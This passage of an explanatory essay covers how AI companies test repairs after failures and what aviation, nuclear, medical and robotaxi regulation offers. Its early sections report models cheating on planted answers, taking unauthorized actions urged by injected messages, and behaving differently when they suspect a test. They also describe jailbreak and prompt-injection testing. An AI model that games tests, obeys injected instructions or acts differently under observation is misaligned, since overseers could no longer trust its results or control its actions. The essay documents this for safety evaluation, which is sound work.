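independent ones. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs are worth about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

OpenAI tested its "dots", always-on agents that handle email and other tasks, by sending 16,600 malicious emails in 100 simulated runs. None succeeded. If every email were an independent trial, the upper bound on the attacks' success rate would be about 0.02%. If emails in the same run tend to succeed or fail together, it is better to treat each run as one trial, which gives a bound of 3%. The appropriate bound probably lies between the two.

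Even 300 different scenarios sample only the situations their authors imagined. Engineers can do better by basing some scenarios on the real conversations found in the search for the same failure elsewhere.

### How far a repair reaches

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested how well a defence built from a few examples would block new attacks. The researchers started with one example of each of several kinds of jailbreak, used a language model to write many similar attacks, and trained a classifier to block them. Successful attacks became more than 240 times rarer for the kinds in the training set, and more than 15 times rarer for new variants. If half of the attacks had worked before, roughly 0.2% of the familiar ones and 3% of the new variants would still work. Training on one example of each kind can therefore greatly reduce successful attacks, but a company that tested only the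 familiar kinds would have greatly overestimated its protection against new variants.

Newer models can resist far more of the attacks that worked on earlier ones. On a fixed set of jailbreaks for severe violence, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 98.3%, compared with 48.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For high-risk biology, the refusal rate rose from 5.8% to 97.3%. The comparison favors Astra because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. But half of them came from an attacker that was not used in training, so Astra must have learned more than how to refuse the specific attacks it was trained on.

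Old cybersecurity jailbreaks produced no working exploits, but OpenAI searched for new techniques and found some that got the model to help develop exploits. The company then added protections against them. A regression test built from the old jailbreaks would have missed the new techniques, so a company also has to keep looking for new attacks.

#### A test built from the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in are a good example of testing for the cause of an incident. Impossible hacking problems had contributed to the break-in, so engineers took the hardest problems from the same set and planted a second answer in the surrounding test equipment, where an honest agent should not look.

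Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted answer in 55.4% of cases. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on imitations of this test but did penalize cheating on other tasks, so Astra seems to have applied what it learned to a new situation. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and is limited evidence about other work.

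In a second test, OpenAI left a simulated version of the agents' unsanctioned message board where the model would find it, with messages urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorized action in 52% of cases and Astra in none. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, did so in 11%. OpenAI designed the test to provoke bad behavior, so these are not the rates in ordinary use, but the difference between Astra and GPT-6 Sol shows that a company has to test every model in a family.

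### How regression tests go wrong

The easiest mistake is to fix the test case without fixing the cause. In the drug incident, an engineer could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to remember kidney disease. The original conversation would then pass the test, but a patient with liver disease would still be in danger.

A test can also pass because it never runs the faulty code. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. According to the company's root-cause analysis, a new kind of detection rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. In earlier tests and releases, the 21st field had contained a wildcard, meaning "match anything", so the software never had to read the missing value. The July file had a specific value in that field, so the software tried to read the missing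 value and crashed the computers. CrowdStrike added a check on the number of fields and tests that put specific values in each one. It also began releasing such files in stages instead of to all customers at once. An AI company can similarly give a new model to 1% of users first, though that group may be too small to reveal a rare harm.

#### Leaks and models that recognise tests

If test conversations get into the training data, the model may learn the right answers without learning the general lesson. OpenAI suspects that past exposure inflated the results of a public test of hacking ability, on which GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7%. Its best success rate was 5.5% on an internal version based on recently disclosed flaws. The two versions may differ in difficulty and scoring, so exposure may not explain the whole gap. To keep held-back tests out of the training data, a company can keep them off the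 internet and put a unique string of characters in each file so that engineers can find and remove copies. It should also write some new scenarios after training has finished, as OpenAI did for several of Astra's tests.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. When OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, Astra's written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% for the real work on which the simulation was based. To check whether this distorted its results for GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI left out every task on which any model's written reasoning showed such a suspicion. Sol then had 37% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than its predecessor, instead of 36%. This is reassuring, but the check can't detect a model that recognises a test without writing it down. Scenarios that closely follow real conversations, including typing errors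 and changes of subject, are harder to recognise as tests.

#### Suites that only grow

After several years, a company may have 200 regression tests. If each has a 1% chance of failing by bad luck, at least one will fail in 87% of releases, and staff will soon learn to ignore failures. The workload also grows, since 200 tests of 3,000 conversations each require 600,000 conversations for every release.

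OpenAI has retired two of its tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models pass nearly every case. That makes sense for tests that measure progress, but a model is supposed to get a perfect score on a regression test almost every time, so high scores are not a reason to retire one. A company can instead merge tests for failures that share a cause, run a small selection after every change and save the full set for major releases. It should delete a test only when the failure has become impossible, for example because the company has withdrawn the feature.

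Tests also need checking when they change. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the test. When it updated its alignment tests the same month, it also ran the older models on the new versions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempts on the planted answer was 59.6% on the new version, compared with 55.4% on the original. Comparing a new model's result with the original figure would have mixed a change in the test with a change in the model.

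### Testing reviewers and the decision to refer

Software tests can't show whether a person will close a dangerous case. In the poisoning example, the reviewer's screen hid the message that named a real colleague. After changing the screen, the company can put invented conversations with the same structure into the normal review queue and see whether reviewers escalate them.

The test conversations have to look real. OpenAI used real records to test an AI reviewer that approves or blocks agents' actions. It took records of work by its employees' agents and made small edits that turned a permitted action into a forbidden one, such as deleting the sentence in which the user gave permission. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer blocked ordinary work. A company could make similar test cases from conversations with people, for example by removing all personal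 details from a harmless crime story and then adding a named victim.

Reviewers remember cases, so each should see a scenario only once, which keeps the samples small. Before the repair, five of six reviewers closed the flag. If three of 30 now close a similar one, the new screen has clearly helped, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 24%.

Some test cases should go through the whole chain, from the classifier to the specialists who decide on referrals. Staff can submit one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and record how long each stage takes. A separate register must list the invented accounts, and whoever contacts the police must check it first so that officers don't search for someone who doesn't exist. Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests.

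The company should also test its leaders, because leaders reportedly decided against referring the Tumbler Ridge account. Twice a year, someone outside the chain of command could give executives a disguised case with the reviewers' advice, and record what they decide and why. If they overrule sound advice in the exercise, the company can change who makes the decision before a real case arrives.

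## How aviation, medicine, nuclear power and other fields respond to misses

An AI company that follows every step described so far still decides for itself when to restrict the product, what caused the failure and whether the repair is good enough. Industries with a longer history of disasters give some of these decisions to outsiders.

| Field | Who can order an emergency restriction | Who investigates | What lets the restriction end | Who checks the repair |
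|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can't regulate or fine | Each aircraft passes an inspection that the FAA has approved | Airline mechanics, under FAA oversight |
| US nuclear power | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The operator, plus an NRC team after serious events | After the worst failures, the NRC approves the restart | The operator, then NRC inspectors |
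| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though most recalls are voluntary | The manufacturer, with FDA inspections | The FDA closes the recall | The manufacturer, whose records the FDA can inspect |
| Robotaxis in California | The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV); a federal regulator can order recalls | The company, the federal regulator and sometimes the NTSB | The DMV accepts the company's evidence | The company; the federal regulator can reopen the question |
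| AI developers | Usually only the company | The company, or outsiders it invites | The company decides | The company |

The last row has exceptions. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, but it has no AI regulator with standing powers like the FAA's.

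### Grounding the Boeing 737-9

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA sent *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) to the owners and operators of such aircraft. It prohibited further flights until someone had inspected the aircraft and corrected any faults. The agency requested public comments later, when it issued the same order as an ordinary rule (FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, 2024).

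Boeing proposed instructions for the inspection, but on January 12 the FAA (2024) refused to approve them without more data. AviationPros' *FAA Lays Out Extensive Inspection and Maintenance Process* (2024) reports that the agency reviewed the results of 40 inspections before approving a final version on January 24. According to ch-aviation, mechanics had to examine specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings, inspect both door plugs closely and retighten the fasteners. Each of the 171 grounded aircraft could return to service once it had passed.

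The FAA therefore ended the grounding before anyone had established the cause. Two weeks later the NTSB reported that four bolts meant to hold the plug had been missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. The FAA could let the fleet fly without this finding because a mechanic can check for a bolt without knowing why another aircraft lacked one. The agency kept a separate restriction on the factory for longer, refusing to let Boeing expand 737 MAX production until October 2025.

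AI companies could separate the two questions in the same way. In the drug case, the company could restore answers about doses once the repaired system passes its tests, but hold back its next model until investigators know why the old tests contained only short conversations.

The NTSB's separation from the FAA also mattered. In its final report in June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight of its workers and listed the FAA's ineffective supervision as a contributing factor. The FAA would have found it harder to criticize its own supervision. Wei and Heim add that companies cooperate more readily with the NTSB because it has no regulatory power and because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

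### Reactors and medical devices: checking that the repair worked

American nuclear plants must run a corrective-action programme, in which staff record every fault, from a leaking valve to a missed inspection. For significant faults, federal rules require the operator to find the cause and act "to preclude repetition". Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work at the plants and read these records. After serious problems, they also check the operator's extent-of-condition review, which looks for the same fault elsewhere in the plant.

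The nuclear power industry learned to look for problems beyond a single plant after a near miss that too few people had heard about. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and no one was harmed. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted. Later in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which plants now share reports of such events.

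Davis-Besse also shows how a register can fail. In 2001, after operators of other plants had found cracks in the nozzles on their reactor lids, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator negotiated a delay until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Staff had recorded rust and acid deposits for years, but no one had connected them. The plant stayed shut for two years.

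Medical device makers must take corrective and preventive action (CAPA). They record the investigation and the repair in a CAPA file, and then must verify that the repair works and causes no new damage. The international standard that the FDA adopted in February 2026 keeps this requirement.

The second part of that check can matter as much as the first. In 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because the sound-damping foam inside could crumble and users could inhale the pieces. The company fitted a different foam, but in late 2022 it had to recall some of the repaired ventilators because the new foam could come loose and block the flow of air.

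The equivalent at an AI company would be for every post-mortem to set a date for checking the repair and a numerical target for it to meet. In the drug case, for example, someone other than the engineer who made the repair would sample real conversations about doses three months later, and confirm that dangerous answers were below the agreed limit and that needless refusals hadn't risen. Hospitals would benefit from the same practice, because their root-cause analyses often end in training and reminders.

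### Robotaxis: AI systems that regulators can recall

#### Cruise and the missing sentence

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet, as Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024) describes. The software had tried to pull over when it should have stayed still, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, which Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

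California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later, 24 days after the crash, whereas the Boeing fleet had stopped flying within about a day. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars for a software update.

Cruise's crash reports to regulators did more lasting damage than the software fault, which was fairly easy to describe and repair. The reports left out the dragging, and in 2024 Cruise accepted a $1.5 million penalty and amended four earlier reports. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, the settlement also required a plan for better reporting and two years of quarterly meetings with NHTSA, which the agency could extend to three years. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report. The fines were trivial for a company of its size, but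 it could not operate without regulators' trust. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

#### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has had a harder time with repairs. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation of why its cars drove past stopped school buses. The cars already had a feature that made them move on when they were blocking a bus. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' intentions. The two together, but neither alone, sometimes caused a car waiting for a school bus to classify itself as blocking the bus and drive off while the red lights were still flashing.

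Through its own monitoring, Waymo identified the first known case of one of its vehicles illegally passing a school bus, which occurred on September 22. It decided on an urgent repair on October 30 and finished installing it on November 17, but did not file the formal recall of 3,067 vehicles until December 10. In the meantime, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were going to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed the repair was sufficient, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

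On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers were making the same mistake. New driving software couldn't have corrected the assistant's answer. Similarly, an AI company may repair its classifier after a miss, only for a human reviewer to wrongly close the next case.

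In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the December recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the repair. That doesn't prove that the original fault survived, because the period after the repair was much longer than the two months before it, and some incidents had other causes. But a car that doesn't stop for a school bus can endanger children whatever the cause, so the test of a repair has to count every such violation.

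#### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's construction-zone recall shows that a failure can recur after a company decides for itself to lift a restriction. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25.

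The failures recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. None involved a collision or an injury. In one of the best-known episodes, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets and recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

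This time Waymo can't lift the California restriction on its own. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must first give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV hasn't said how much evidence is enough or how long its review will take. Waymo can gather evidence in the meantime because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

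Rare failures take a long time to rule out. The incidents of April and May fell on three days in about five weeks, or roughly one day every two weeks. Even if the repair had done nothing, Waymo would have had a 5% chance of going six weeks without an incident. It would need six incident-free weeks of normal driving to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen, and 60 to be confident that it had fallen by nine-tenths. Few companies would keep a product off the market for a year, so a cautious return starts with a small part of the fleet and a rule for when to stop again.

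Regulators can also keep a case open while a company relies on temporary limits. When Waymo recalled its cars over flooded roads in May 2026, it had already restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps but had no final repair. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing one. By late November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes as well, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

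Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, a ban that moves passengers into ordinary taxis could cause more injuries than it prevents.

### Evidence of overreaction

#### Doctors after a memorable case

Ly (2021) studied about 417,000 visits by patients with shortness of breath to 7,370 emergency doctors at 104 US veterans' hospitals. Shortness of breath can be a sign of a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs, and the doctors normally tested 9% of these patients for one. In the ten days after a doctor had seen a patient with an embolism, the testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points. Over the following 50 days, it did not differ significantly from the usual rate.

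One patient's clot is almost no evidence of the next patient's risk, so the extra tests look like a reaction to a vivid memory. They may still have been useful if doctors normally test too little. The rise in testing doesn't show whether doctors do test too little, or whether patients fared any better.

The reaction can last longer when doctors feel they caused the harm. Choudhry and colleagues (2006) followed 530 Ontario doctors, each with a patient who had bled seriously while taking warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes. Over the next 90 days, the odds that these doctors prescribed warfarin to similar patients fell by 21%, a result at the edge of statistical significance. When a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, doctors didn't significantly change what they prescribed. They seem to have reacted more strongly to harm from giving a treatment than to harm from not giving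 it. An AI company often faces more pressure over harm it failed to prevent, because missed attackers attract more attention than needless bans.

#### Child protection after Baby P

Peter Connelly, known in the press as Baby P, died in London in August 2007 at the age of 17 months. Social workers, doctors and police had seen him during months of abuse. The case became a national scandal in November 2008, when the trial of the adults responsible ended. English councils made about 6,500 applications to take children into care in the year to March 2009 and about 8,800 the next year, a rise of 36%. They made about 11,000 in 2012–13. The number of children in care rose more slowly, from about 61,000 in March 2009 to 68,000 in March 2013.

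The timing makes it likely that the scandal contributed, but there is no comparison group. Court fees had risen steeply in 2008, which probably held applications down beforehand and exaggerated the later jump. The recession may also have put more families in difficulty.

It is unclear whether children were safer as a result. When Cafcass, the body that represents children in English family courts, asked its staff about a sample of the new applications, they considered most justified. Deaths like Peter's are too rare for national figures to show an effect. Two American studies come closer to an answer by comparing similar children whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient investigators. In Illinois, Doyle (2007) found that older children on the borderline of removal did better if they stayed at home. In Michigan, Gross and Baron (2022) found that borderline children placed in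 foster care suffered less maltreatment and did better at school. So a large increase in removals may help or harm children, depending on the quality of the care that follows. Similarly, the effect of an AI company's referrals may depend on what the police or a helpline do next.

#### Airport screening after the failed tests

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried fake weapons or explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. The government replaced the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), retrained its officers and largely stopped sending passengers without background checks through the faster lanes. By the spring of 2016, queues at some airports were so long that about 70,000 American Airlines customers had missed flights that year, by the airline's count.

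The stricter procedures were only part of the reason. The TSA also had several thousand fewer screeners than in 2013, while passenger numbers had grown. Like the invented AI company, which tightened its threshold without adding reviewers, the TSA had made screening stricter without adding screeners. Overtime and several hundred new officers shortened the queues that summer.

Detection may have improved a little. In 2017, ABC News reported that screeners had failed about 80% of the time in a new round of tests, compared with 96% in 2015. The full results are secret and the tests may have differed in difficulty, so the gain is uncertain.

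The doctors in Ly's study returned to their usual practice on their own within days. But rules remain in force until someone changes them, as Meta's lowered thresholds did after October 2023.

### What transfers to AI companies

When the FAA grounded the 737-9, it knew how many aircraft there were and where to look on each one, and the design would be the same a month later. A large AI company may replace its model within weeks and serve a billion people, who use it for purposes nobody has listed. Some of them are trying to defeat its safeguards, whereas the door plug inspections faced no adversary. An AI company therefore can't certify a repair once and for all.

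Other practices transfer more easily. A company can write down the conditions for ending a restriction and let someone outside the product team judge whether the company has met them. Nuclear plants send each other descriptions of serious failures, and an AI company can do the same with its competitors, whose models may have the same weakness. Descriptions of unsafe conditions are fairly safe to share, but Wei and Heim warn that details of a security flaw can help attackers. The company could send those details only to other developers' security teams and publish a summary once those developers have fixed their systems.

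Finance has a better model than aviation for continuous harm spread thinly over a large population, which Gomez and colleagues call "standing conditions." For example, chatbots may worsen the mental health of some of their hundreds of millions of users without any single event, like a plane crash, to investigate. Banks face a similar problem with fraud, so they compare losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a preset limit. An AI company could do the same with unsafe answers to people in crisis. But a limit based on the normal level accepts that level, which may already be too high.

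### Should AI have an independent investigator?

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for one. METR could investigate OpenAI's agents only on terms the company set. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the public has had to rely on lawsuits, anonymous employees and the company's letters to learn why nobody called the police. A board with legal powers could demand the case file, interview executives as well as reviewers, and compare the failure with those at other companies.

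Such a board should not be able to fine anyone. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely manage both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable. The FAA handed pilots' reports to NASA because of the same problem. Wei and Heim also point out that a regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents that reflect badly on it. Besides separating the two roles in aviation, the US bars the NTSB's accident reports from civil damages suits by law. A similar rule for AI would make it less risky for engineers to speak candidly.

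The best argument against a board is that it would be slow. The NTSB took more than 17 months to publish its final report on the door plug, and in that time an AI company might retire the model and rewrite its safeguards. The board could publish its first facts within a month, as the NTSB usually does, and require the company to keep a sealed copy of the model for testing. Even a late report would be useful if it concerned the referral rule or how executives make decisions, because these change more slowly than models.

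Expertise and privacy are harder problems. Many of the people who could investigate a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor, and the evidence includes users' private conversations. The board would also need a way to learn of cases, because harm from chatbots surfaces in scattered places such as hospitals, schools and police stations. Harm from pesticides is similarly scattered, and Wei and Heim describe how American pesticide monitoring collects reports from farm workers, doctors and poison control centers. The board could investigate only a few of the many reports, so it would need a narrow rule for choosing them, such as taking only cases that involve a death or a near miss that could have killed many people.

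The United States tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022. The board spent about eight months investigating a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented it. The report was blunt and specific, which suggests that outsiders can investigate a large software company. But the board could not compel anyone to hand over evidence, and some of its members worked for Microsoft's competitors. In January 2025 the government dismissed all the members while they were investigating a Chinese operation against telephone companies. An AI board would need its powers and its members' terms of office written into law.

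The NTSB already investigates safety failures in driverless cars. It is investigating Waymo's school-bus violations with the company and the Austin school district as parties, and it can recommend changes to either. A small board with a similar arrangement for the most severe AI failures seems worth its cost, mainly because AI companies' own investigations leave out the questions the companies would least like to answer.
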